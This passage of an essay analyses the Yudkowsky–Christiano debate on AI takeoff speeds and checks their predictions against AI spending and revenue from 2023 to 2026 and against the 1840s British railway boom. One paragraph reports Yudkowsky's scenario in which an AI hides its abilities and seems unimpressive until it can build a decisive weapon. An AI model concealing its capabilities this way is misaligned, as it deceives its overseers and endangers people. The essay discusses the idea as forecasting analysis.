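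Yudkowsky developed the argument in his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he found that historical analogies supported contradictory conclusions, so he tried to reason about how an AI would improve itself. One passage discusses Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every year and a half. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected the trend to continue even after machines became smarter than people.

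Yudkowsky imagined minds that think a million times faster than humans, so that they do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He doubted that they would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. If thinking time were the only limit, they would need about 47 seconds, though factories and experiments would slow them down. Economic trends reflect the speed at which people work, so they are a poor guide to progress once much faster minds do the work.

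### A precursor with almost none of the effect

Christiano's argument about investment assumes that a slightly weaker system has a slightly smaller effect. Yudkowsky rejected that assumption in Yudkowsky and Christiano, arguing that a precursor can contain 95 percent of the technology but have less than a tenth of the impact. His main example was chimpanzees. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the step to humans led to mathematics, guns and spaceships.

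Christiano's reply, that evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful, left open what had changed in the brain. Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, joined the debate on 21 September 2021 and discussed this question with Christiano and Yudkowsky. If humans are mostly chimpanzees with larger brains, ability grows with scale, and developers who pay for larger systems will see returns along the way. But if humans needed a new design, the returns to scale could be poor until somebody found it.

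Christiano thought the difference was mainly size. Yudkowsky objected that dinosaurs and elephants should then have become intelligent first, since a large animal needs a smaller share of its energy to run a bigger brain. He concluded that the ancestors of humans had better algorithms, which made extra neurons worth the energy they used. Christiano answered that birds get a lot of intelligence from small brains that use little energy, so evolution clearly does not make every available improvement. He added that brains had been growing unusually fast in both birds and primates long before humans appeared.

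When Cotra pressed him, Yudkowsky said his view required a major change of design between dinosaurs and humans, but not between chimpanzees and humans. He still expected many smaller changes to brain circuitry in the last few million years. This weakens the example, because if the important design came much earlier, the final step looks more like scaling up, which is what AI developers spend money on.

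The example of the first nuclear reactor doesn't depend on guesses about extinct animals. Physicists built the reactor as a pile of material in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Yudkowsky pointed out that it had a precursor, since an almost-critical pile existed an hour before the critical one. But earlier nuclear experiments had produced little net power. He guaranteed that people could find similar precursors after any fast takeoff, and said they would not be the kind that transforms society.

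He also asked where to find the earlier company with 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, or the cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin with a tenth of its transactions. These are weaker examples because customers gather around the largest marketplace or currency, so a rival can be nearly as good and still earn very little.

Yudkowsky also suggested that a capable system might have little visible effect because it was hiding its abilities. He argued that an AI that could conceal only 95 percent of what it was doing would wait, while one certain of complete concealment would act. In the Astral Codex Ten illustration, an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs 800 to build a decisive weapon, so its best strategy is to seem unimpressive for a year. This would hold down spending only if the AI did badly at the paid work its developers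 watch most closely.

### Regulation and slow adoption

Yudkowsky thought most of the economy would not adopt what weak AI could offer. He said researchers can already design a vaccine in a day but then spend years getting permission to sell it, so designing one in an hour would change little. He also blamed regulation for most of the cost of airplanes and said that building houses was illegal. He thought the company that ended the world might be able to build a true self-driving car with the same technology, but that the world would end a few years before the car could reach the market.

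Reliability was part of the problem, because he thought a car that handles 99 percent of road situations had almost no economic value. Cities could gain a great deal by building fenced streets for such cars, but he did not expect any to do so.

Bitcoin was his example of a technology that got past regulators. An improved version of e-gold, an earlier digital currency, would have failed because e-gold was already illegal, but Bitcoin held off regulators long enough to reach a value of a trillion dollars. He thought the economy rewarded only inventions clever enough to get around the rules, and that AI would have to be one of them to attract similar money.

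Cotra replied that AI could bring huge gains in industries that regulators mostly leave alone and don't deal with the public, such as chip design, software research, manufacturing and shipping logistics. Google was already using machine learning to divide work among its AI chips. Yudkowsky answered that this use would soon reach its limit. He thought a much better programming assistant could matter more widely, but he doubted that even ten times as many programmers would raise world output much, and said he could easily be wrong.

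Christiano did not see why housing and healthcare kept coming up, since nobody expected them to lead explosive growth. He pointed instead to the industry that makes computing hardware, builds data centers and supplies both, which was already worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Yudkowsky partly conceded the point, saying that if compute production were 2.5 percent of world output and then quadrupled, that would start to look like part of a runaway process. The quadrupling would raise world output by only 7.5 percent.

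The regulatory argument explains low revenue better than it explains low investment. Investors hoping for later profits can pay for a data center before AI earns much, and building one doesn't require a drug regulator's approval. The argument also depends on how much of AI's market lies in regulated industries, and programming, which both men discussed, is one of the least regulated.

### A prototype on a neglected branch

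Yudkowsky said a trillion dollars could go into what looked like AI research while the decisive system was a strange prototype off to one side. He compared the prototype's place in AI spending to that of the Wright brothers' airplane in all spending on machines for travel, and that of the first atomic bomb in all military research. Before AlphaGo, other companies had invested billions in better software, but no other team of about 15 people with a large company's computers was building a system like it.

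Christiano's view, as Yudkowsky understood it, rules out what the investor Peter Thiel calls a secret, something people could find out but few believe. If somebody can spend $1 billion on the key method before anyone else has spent $100 million on it, the sequence of training runs is no longer smooth. Yudkowsky did not think investors were thorough enough to prevent this. He cited the Chinese property company Evergrande, whose troubles he had read about several weeks before the markets reacted sharply. The markets were late even though many more people can trade shares than can build AI.

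Christiano asked Yudkowsky for a technology other than nuclear weapons that had made the kind of jump Yudkowsky expected from AI, with a prototype going straight from doing nothing to having a large impact. Yudkowsky offered three main candidates.

* **The Wright Flyer.** Christiano said that inventors had to make airplanes much better before they mattered, and that this was why so few people had been working on them.
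* **AlphaFold 2**, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and that shocked specialists with its accuracy. Christiano did not know what it was good for or how many people worked on the problem, and guessed that its value was small.
* **EfficientZero**, which reportedly learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames of play. In Christiano and Yudkowsky, on 3 November 2021, Yudkowsky said that if the result held up it refuted Christiano's view in an area where DeepMind had made a substantial effort. But learning a game from little data is a research measure, and customers were not paying for it.

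None of these went from useless to decisive in a field where many people were already spending heavily on the same goal. The atomic bomb comes closest, and Christiano called it the outer limit of what looked plausible for AI. He estimated that the project took only a couple of percent of American spending on munitions, so someone who knew only the total would have had little idea that the bomb was coming. A field's total spending can therefore hide a decisive project, but a project that costs tens of billions of dollars, as this one did, is harder to hide.

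Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed the airplane example again in a later conversation. Cotra explained that Christiano expects smooth progress in things many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of a mile of travel, but not in something like the height flown, which almost nobody was working on. In her account of his view, AI of the relevant kind had already had its first flight, which, like the Wright brothers', was not immediately a huge deal. Yudkowsky replied that one day the airplane flew, and fitting it into the history of travel afterward would not have helped anyone predict it.

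Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, questioned whether ships and bridges were relevant. He argued that how crude the first version of a technology is depends mostly on its physical properties, so the history of unrelated inventions should count for little. Carl Shulman, a researcher who sided with Christiano here, replied that the history includes past computer science, and that large jumps from a single idea are rare when thousands of people are contributing. He also found the timing suspicious. AI would already be starting to speed up its own development, which could produce very fast growth without any secret method, so a huge jump from a new algorithm at exactly that moment would be a "separate, additional miracle".

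Shulman's point reduces the probability of a jump but does not rule one out. It is also weaker if the jump itself starts the self-improvement, because the timing of the two events would then not be a coincidence.

### When self-improvement starts to compound

The multiplication factor of a nuclear pile is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron causes in the next generation. Yudkowsky used it to answer Christiano's claim that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it. At a factor of 0.999, a pile that starts with 1,000 neutrons has about 7 left after 5,000 generations. At 1.001, it has about 148,000. A very small change in the pile's design can therefore determine whether the reaction dies out or runs away.

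A similar calculation for AI shows when there would be a warning. Suppose each improvement to an AI system allows it to find r further improvements of the same size. If r is below 1, one improvement by human researchers leads to a total of 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) improvements, including the first.

| Further improvements per improvement (r) | Total from one human improvement |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
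| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

If r starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 each year, researchers achieve twice as much as they would alone in the first year and ten times as much in the fifth, and the process runs away in the sixth. That is roughly Christiano's picture, and developers would have strong reasons to spend more throughout. If one new design instead raises r from 0.5 to 1.1, researchers go from achieving twice as much to runaway growth in a single step. A threshold therefore produces a fast takeoff only if developers also skip the range just below it, and whether they will is the same question as whether there will be useful precursors.

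A commenter on the September exchange criticized the comparison with a nuclear pile. In a pile, the amount of fissile material sets the multiplication factor, while the number of neutrons grows explosively. In AI, the growing ability would also determine its own growth rate, and it could meet diminishing returns as easy improvements run out.

Christiano framed the disagreement in terms of how long an AI system would take to improve itself to vastly superhuman ability without help. He guessed that this time halves every year, and thought a system that needs two hours must come years after one that needs two years. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but doubted that the two-year system would clearly arrive more than two years before the two-hour one. If it did not, the faster system could finish first.

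Two years is 8,760 times as long as two hours, or about 13 halvings. At Christiano's rate of one halving a year, the faster system would arrive 13 years after the slower one. It would overtake the slower system within those two years only if the time halved about every eight weeks. Christiano based his guess on the general pace of hardware and software, since nobody had measured how long a system takes to improve itself. Cotra suggested that the two men's real disagreement was about the starting point. Early systems cannot improve themselves however long they run, so the time starts at infinity. She thought Yudkowsky expected it to drop from there to something fairly short, while Christiano expected it to drop to something long and then keep falling.

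### What Yudkowsky said about money in 2021

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky said that Christiano's forecast of trillions for AI sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He thought investment would grow quickly mainly if AI could make huge profits without regulators effectively stopping it. He could imagine a language model that persuaded hundreds of millions of susceptible people to give away their income, earned trillions and attracted matching investment, but this was not what he mainly expected.

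He was more open to ordinary AI products becoming important before AGI. When Christiano asked whether he would be surprised if ten years passed and AI was a big deal but not yet AGI, he said he would be mildly surprised. He said that self-driving cars, a far better programming assistant, and a hundred-billion-dollar AI companion industry might exist by then.

A week later, they discussed spending on AGI projects more directly. Christiano suggested that Google might spend $100 billion training one model, a figure he thought was only slightly high. He estimated that everything needed to build transformative AI, including chip factories, data centers and research, would cost around $10 trillion. Yudkowsky said he would start to be surprised, though not very, if AGI received more investment than a TSMC chip factory.

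| What might happen before the jump | Yudkowsky's position in September 2021 |
|---|---|
| World output doubles in four years | Would not happen |
| Trillions in AI research and revenue | "Pretty darn prohibited" |
| Over $50 billion for a particular AGI project | Possible, but weak evidence for Christiano |
| $10 trillion for such projects | Possible, but perhaps 20 times more expected on Christiano's view |
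| AI raises world growth to 10 percent in a year | Possible, but much more like Christiano's forecast |
| $100 billion industry in AI companions | Possible |
| $1 trillion in what looks like AI research | Possible, with the decisive system coming from elsewhere |
| Codex stagnates for five years, or leaps ahead within two | Neither would be very surprising |

Yudkowsky made the remark about $1 trillion in AI research just over an hour after calling Christiano's trillions prohibited. The two statements are compatible if he meant that such spending was unlikely but, if it happened, would not refute his view of the jump. The $10 trillion comparison is also inexact, because Yudkowsky was talking about particular AGI projects, while Christiano's figure covered the whole industry behind them.

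The claims that ruled out some futures were mostly about revenue, growth and the size of projects, and were based largely on regulation. The arguments about precursors, neglected branches and compounding returns are compatible with almost any amount of earlier spending, including very little. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky predicted crazy events at the end and none beforehand, which made it hard to know what his model ruled out. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not think he knew much about the period before the end.

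Christiano also described what would move him toward Yudkowsky's view: slow growth of AI overall, systems that looked very smart but added little value, and large breaks in the relationship between a model's size and its performance. He thought a fast takeoff became significantly more likely the further total spending fell below his $10 trillion figure.

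## How much was spent from 2023 to 2026, set against the predictions

Christiano's $10 trillion estimate covered the whole industry behind transformative AI, and nobody publishes a matching total. The closest substitute is the combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. From the start of 2022 to the end of 2026, they will have spent about $1.7 trillion on everything they build, two thirds of it in the last two years.

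### Capital expenditure since 2022

The figures up to 2025 come from the companies' own results, with Microsoft's quarters added up by calendar year. The 2026 figures are the plans the companies gave with their third-quarter results in October, which Fitzgerald (2026) collected in *Follow the CAPEX*. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (plan) | 2027 (forecast) |
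|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 131 | 220 | |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | |
| Microsoft | 28 | 41 | 76 | 118 | 170 | |
| Meta | 32 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | |
| Total | 155 | 154 | 251 | 412 | 720–740 | 1,000–1,163 |

Guidance for 2027 does not yet include figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely unless the industry deliberately slows down. The upper figure comes from Bank of America. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reported it as a maximum, and the bank may have included other large cloud companies.

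Total capex was flat in 2023, as Amazon and Meta cut back while Microsoft spent almost 50 percent more. The total then grew by 63 percent in 2024 and 64 percent in 2025, and will grow by about 77 percent in 2026 if the plans hold. Planned spending for 2026 is about three quarters of the previous four years combined. In 2021 Christiano said he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if one year's research spending reached ten times everything spent before it. Capex is a different measure from research spending, but no year in this series comes close to an increase of that size.

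Some of the money has nothing to do with AI. In the third quarter of 2026 Amazon spent $78.7 billion, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud business and the rest to warehouses, delivery and other things. Excluding Amazon's non-cloud spending lowers the four companies' $210 billion for the quarter by 13 percent. Alphabet put the vast majority of its capital spending into computing infrastructure, with about 65 percent of that going to servers and networking equipment and 35 percent to data centers. But the same machines also run search, video and ordinary cloud storage.

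None of the four companies reports AI capex separately. A crude estimate is to treat the $155 billion of 2022 as the cost of ordinary business, which leaves about $575 billion for AI in 2026. That estimate is probably somewhat high for these companies, because ordinary business would have grown too.

The totals also leave out some spending. For example, Meta owns only a fifth of the data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that it will lease from 2028 and 2029, which are expected to cost $41 billion. The totals exclude chip factories and the spending of smaller cloud companies too. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) mentions a $40 billion deal in which SpaceX leases AI chips and servers from the investment firm Apollo.

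Published totals differ because they use different definitions, though this matters less than these omissions. Fitzgerald puts spending for the first nine months of 2026 at over $515 billion, while *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish market report, gives $496.7 billion, up from $257.4 billion a year earlier. The gap seems to come mainly from equipment the companies obtained through finance leases, which Fitzgerald includes.

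Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Its third-quarter capex was $45.2 billion, below the $50.7 billion analysts had expected, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Supply problems caused that shortfall, rather than a loss of interest in spending.

### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

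OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell the most AI models directly. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, published the company's run rates for 2023 to 2025 in January 2026. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* compiled Anthropic's early figures from the company and the press. Anthropic has since published its own figures in connection with its stock market listing, for which it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October.

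| Date | OpenAI | Basis | Anthropic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $2 billion | Company | $0.09 billion (January 2024) | Compiled |
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | Company | $1 billion | Compiled |
| End of 2025 | over $20 billion | Company | $9 billion | Compiled |
| Late May 2026 | | | $47 billion | Compiled |
| End of July 2026 | | | $65 billion | Press report |
| End of September 2026 | about $50 billion | Press, unnamed sources | $71 billion | Company filing |
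| End of October 2026 | | | $81 billion | Company filing |
| End of November 2026 | about $50 billion | Press report | | |

According to The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO*, Anthropic calculates its annualized revenue by scaling up 28 days of usage fees and one month of subscriptions to a full year.

OpenAI's figures for 2026 are much less certain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on one unnamed person, who described a call with investors on 10 November, and OpenAI declined to comment. GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) puts annualized revenue at about $50 billion, whereas press reports in late September had put it near $70 billion. Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026) attributes the lower figure partly to a different accounting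 treatment, but no stronger source confirms this.

The quarterly revenue can be used to check the run rate. If sales grew 50 percent from one quarter to the next at a steady monthly pace and came to $10 billion in the third quarter, September's sales were about $3.8 billion. That is an annual run rate of about $46 billion for the month and close to $50 billion by its end. Reaching $70 billion would have required a sudden jump in sales in the last weeks of the quarter.

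EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives the latest revenue figure, which is unchanged from two months earlier, and reports that quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below the company's projections. If that is right, OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn, but this is a single report from a minor outlet.

The companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic records the share that cloud resellers keep as a marketing cost, so its revenue includes that share. Comparing each company's revenue with its own past revenue is safer than comparing the two companies.

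### How much went into training

Capex shows how many chips companies are buying but not how they use them. The best public evidence on how they use them comes from Anthropic, which rents most of its compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses the company's accounts to calculate the share that goes to R&D.

| Anthropic's compute bill | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
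|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

The last category grew fivefold in a year, to about two thirds of the bill. Tom's Hardware estimated the figures in the lower two rows, and Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its shared machines between uses. The category also includes Claude use by Anthropic's own staff, so training alone cost less, by an unknown amount.

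Customers paid for most of this spending. Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers and the fees of partners and resellers. That came to roughly $10.7 billion in the half-year, 1.8 times its bill for training, research and internal use. After staff and all other costs, it made an operating loss of $693 million. Christiano's argument requires a system below human level to repay most of its training cost within months, which happened in this case.

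Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* relays OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion from an audited statement that reached the press but was not filed publicly. Nearly half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, but these figures do not separate training from serving.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an estimate of the training compute of any closed frontier model released this year. Anthropic's bill allows only a loose guess at the scale. At the price in Davidson's example, 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the $5.93 billion would have bought about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Newer chips provide more FLOP per dollar, but a single training run would have used only part of the total.

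### The 2021 statements against the record

Christiano made the statements in the next table. Most describe the period shortly before AI transforms the economy. He did not say when that would be, so a prediction that has not yet come true is not necessarily wrong.

| Statement in 2021 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trillions of dollars of spending on AI | Likely reached as a running total, not as a yearly rate |
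| Hundreds of billions at one firm on automating AI research | Not reached |
| Buyers bid up the prices of inputs | Happened for memory chips and power capacity |
| Chip making scales up massively | Happened for AI chips, much less for factories |
| AI revenue in the trillions | Far short |
| Smooth growth in revenue | Regular from year to year, but much faster than he guessed |
| Nvidia's markup erodes | Wrong through 2025 |
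| World output doubles in four years | No sign of it |

**Trillions in total.** Subtracting a constant $155 billion a year from the four companies' capex leaves roughly $930 billion for 2023 to 2026. Research budgets, chip factories and other companies' data centers probably push the total past $1 trillion, but "trillions" is less certain. Yearly spending is still below $1 trillion, and forecasts for 2027 only just reach it. Yudkowsky, who had called trillions "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, did worse on this point than Christiano. In his illustration, a boardroom decision to go all in on a promising AI meant spending $100 million. Anthropic spent about 59 times that on training, research and internal use in half a year.

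Alphabet plans $195 to $205 billion of capital expenditure this year, but that covers all its businesses. Anthropic is the company most openly committed to automating AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that builds better AI. Claude already writes about 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code, and in the third quarter the average engineer there contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. These are the company's own counts, and they measure the volume of code, not the pace of research.

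Anthropic is spending about $12 billion a year on training, research and internal use, so a large part of the coding has been automated on a small fraction of the budget Christiano imagined. Anthropic's signed contracts come closer to that budget. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* puts all of its commitments at $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September. Most of that will pay for data centers that Amazon, Google and others build, so adding it to their capex would count the same data centers twice.

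Data centers have helped bid up the prices of memory chips and power plant capacity. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Samsung had raised the prices of some memory chips by up to 60 percent since September, as data centers competed for supply. The price of capacity rose more. PJM, which runs the electricity grid in all or part of 13 eastern US states, pays power plants to be available when it needs them. The price at its auctions rose from $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $270 for the next year and $329 for the year after that. Data centers account for part of the increase, as do plant closures and changes to the auction rules.

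**A scale-up of chip making.** Nvidia's data-center revenue rose from $10.6 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2022 to $115 billion in the one ending in January 2025. Some of the increase came from higher prices, but most of it must have come from selling more chips. Spending on factories grew much less. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, had capex of about $36 billion in 2022 and in January 2026 planned $52 to $56 billion for the year, an increase of about half. Capex grew almost fivefold at the companies that buy from TSMC's largest customers. So far the industry has mostly moved existing capacity toward AI, and new factories take years to build.

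Christiano also thought steel production would stay level or fall. The World Steel Association counted about 1.95 billion tonnes in 2021 and 1.88 billion in 2024. China's property slump accounts for much of the decline, so the decline is weak support for his reasoning about computers.

**Revenue and valuations.** The two companies' run rates of $50 billion and $81 billion total $131 billion, well short of trillions even after adding what Google and Microsoft earn from AI. The speculative rise in share prices that Christiano expected did happen. In the debate, Yudkowsky asked whether he meant valuations higher than Tesla's or Bitcoin's, and put Bitcoin at about a trillion dollars. Anthropic listed in November at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. But Christiano had imagined such valuations financing a significant share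 of world output, and the four companies' capex is still well under 1 percent of the $118 trillion that the world produced last year. He also expected Google and its peers to make up 10 to 20 percent of the US economy. Google's revenue alone is about half a trillion dollars a year, or between 1.5 and 2 percent of US output, up from about 1 percent in 2021.

### Did revenue grow smoothly?

Christiano and Yudkowsky considered settling part of their disagreement with a bet on Codex's income. Christiano would win if it followed a smooth exponential, and Yudkowsky would win if it looked "jumpier". They never agreed on terms. Christiano expected both usefulness and profit to rise more or less smoothly, with the size of each step depending on arbitrary decisions about release timing. Yudkowsky worried that competition could keep earnings far below the value customers got.

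Measured over whole years, growth was regular. OpenAI's revenue run rate tripled in 2024, slightly more than tripled in 2025 and grew about 2.5-fold in the first eleven months of 2026. Friar reported that OpenAI's computing capacity had also roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025 and reached $81 billion ten months later.

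Anthropic's revenue run rate doubled about every two months from January to May 2026, but from May to October it grew at a pace that would take more than six months to double it. Cyprus Mail reports that quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, an increase of over 140 percent. In the third quarter it grew by only 47 percent.

Christiano's guess for Codex, which allowed for at most $320 million a year by now, was far too low. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Code, its programming tool, had passed a run rate of $2.5 billion. Claude Code had reached $1 billion about six months after its public release. Yudkowsky was right about where a big jump in income would come. He had said that if he were to bet on one, he would look to a lightly regulated field such as programming assistants or AI companions.

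It is less clear which man should get the credit for the shape of the curve. In the 2021 debate Christiano argued that if the world could end without warning, products worth $100 billion a year should also appear "out of nowhere". Anthropic's annual revenue came close to that size less than three years after a full year in which it totaled $41 million, but it passed through every size in between and outsiders could follow it. The time between doublings has shrunk, though. In early 2026 investors had about two months to react to each one, while Microsoft's suppliers could not deliver data center capacity on a schedule set many months before.

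### Nvidia's markup

Christiano's clearest miss was about Nvidia, the company that earned the most from the buildout. He had expected competition to erode its tenfold markup on AI chips and customers to eventually move away from its type of chip. He named TSMC's shares as a fair comparison, although he noted that TSMC did not depend much on AI.

The bet looked reasonable for a year, as both shares fell and Nvidia's fell somewhat more. By the end of 2025, however, Nvidia's shares had risen about eightfold since the conversation and TSMC's about two and a half times. Nvidia's markup also grew, contrary to Christiano's forecast. Its gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, rose from 65 percent in the fiscal year ending in January 2022 to 75 percent in the one ending in January 2025, which means its prices went from 2.9 to 4 times cost. These ratios are lower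 than Christiano's tenfold because they cover all of Nvidia's products and costs.

The competition Christiano expected is now visible. Alphabet sells its own AI chips (TPUs) as complete systems to outside customers and reports strong demand. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. But Christiano's wider argument depends on capital moving quickly to where the profits are, and the profits from AI chips were public and very large for several years before a serious rival was selling at scale.

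### DeepSeek and the cost of reaching the frontier

If a small team could build a leading model for a few million dollars, all this spending would be weak evidence of who might jump ahead. DeepSeek, a laboratory that the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer set up in 2023, seemed to have done so. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published in December 2024, presented a model that performed about as well as the leading American ones and gave its training cost as $5.576 million. After DeepSeek released a reasoning model built on V3 the following month, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day.

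DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The run took about 57 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of a leading chip slowed down to comply with US export rules. The report states that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the machines. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips for this run would have cost about $60 million. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's total spending on servers was around $1.6 billion, but that estimate relies on private sources and DeepSeek has not confirmed it.

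The $5.576 million is still a plausible price for the final run. A common rule estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters used per token (a small piece of text) times the number of tokens. V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 5.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, less than twice what Davidson's example assumed for an older chip. DeepSeek spent little because its better methods needed less compute, not because its compute was unusually cheap.

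Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that even this was on trend. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a comparable model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train nine to twelve months earlier, and that the cost of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a $30 million model would cost about $8 million by the time DeepSeek trained V3, not far above the price DeepSeek gave. Amodei was defending his own company and arguing for limits on chip sales to China, and he did not publish Sonnet's exact cost. But DeepSeek matched existing models, which is a much lesser achievement than surpassing them. Its case is good evidence that a later entrant can follow the frontier at a fraction of the first developer's cost.

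Anthropic is a harder case for the slow-takeoff side. Seven people founded it in 2021, and by 2026 its sales had passed OpenAI's. Mowshowitz notes that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it has spent only about $10 billion more than its customers have paid it. Its annualized revenue is about eight times that, which is within the tenfold return that Christiano said would not surprise him, especially since revenue is not profit. Anthropic also depended on data centers that much larger companies had paid for, and nobody has yet taken the lead with a budget in the millions.

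### World output

Economic growth is no closer to meeting the test that defines a slow takeoff than it was in 2021. The IMF's figures for 2025 to 2027 add up to about 10 percent growth over the three years, roughly half of what the test requires in a single year. Growth is still within the 3 to 4 percent a year that Christiano described as ordinary in 2021. His nearer milestone, a single year of 10 percent growth, has not happened either.

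Yudkowsky allowed that spending on this scale might itself raise world output by hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The four companies plan to spend about $320 billion more in 2026 than in 2025. If that whole increase were additional output, it would add about 0.3 percentage points to world growth, but the IMF expects growth to slow this year.

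## Railway, electricity and telecom investment booms compared

Investors have spent enormous sums on AI before it has had much effect on the economy. They also paid for railways, electric power and fiber-optic cable years before most of the benefits arrived. If that is the usual pattern for a technology that many industries can use, the AI buildout so far may be fairly ordinary, and a slow takeoff is only one possible outcome.

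### British railways in the 1840s

British railway investment peaked in 1847 at £43.9 million, which was 7.3 percent of GDP and more than twice the country's military spending (Odlyzko 2010, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*). Nearly all of the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters. The table uses Odlyzko's yearly estimates.

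| Year | Railway investment | Share of GDP | Railway revenue | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | £5.0 million | 1.0% | £5.0 million | £2,328 |
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | £6.1 million | £2,499 |
| 1846 | £30.0 million | 5.2% | £7.5 million | £2,470 |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | £8.4 million | £2,129 |
| 1848 | £33.1 million | 5.7% | £9.8 million | £1,833 |
| 1850 | £13.1 million | 2.5% | £12.7 million | £1,918 |
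| 1855 | £11.3 million | 1.6% | £20.5 million | £2,476 |
| 1860 | £10.9 million | 1.4% | £26.4 million | £2,530 |

Spending on railways lagged behind investors' enthusiasm. Railway companies needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, and Parliament approved the most track in 1846, after the wildest speculation had ended. Building took several more years. In 1850 Parliament approved only 8 miles, yet companies invested as much as they had in 1845, because a line had to be finished to earn even a small return.

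Total revenue grew every year, but the network grew faster. Revenue per mile fell 27 percent between 1845 and 1848 and did not pass its 1845 level until 1856. Odlyzko argues that investors could have foreseen this from reliable measures of demand, which showed that there would not be enough traffic. They ignored the measures partly because of an earlier mania in the 1830s, when railway investment had reached 2 percent of GDP. Share prices collapsed then too, but many of the projects later succeeded, and *This time is different* (Odlyzko 2010) describes the episode as a wildly speculative boom that was profitable for investors. People who had seen the skeptics proved wrong in the 1830s had a reason to discount them in the 1840s.

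Charlotte Brontë's railway shares, first sold at £50, rose to £120 and then fell to £20 by the end of 1849. The Economist wrote in 1855 that railways were an honor to the age but "commercially, they are great failures". The lines kept running. The British economy grew quickly for 25 years from about 1850, though people have argued since the 1850s about how much of that growth was due to railways. In *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025), the historian William Quinn says that paying for railways through a bubble left Britain with a badly designed network that still causes problems.

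### American railroads

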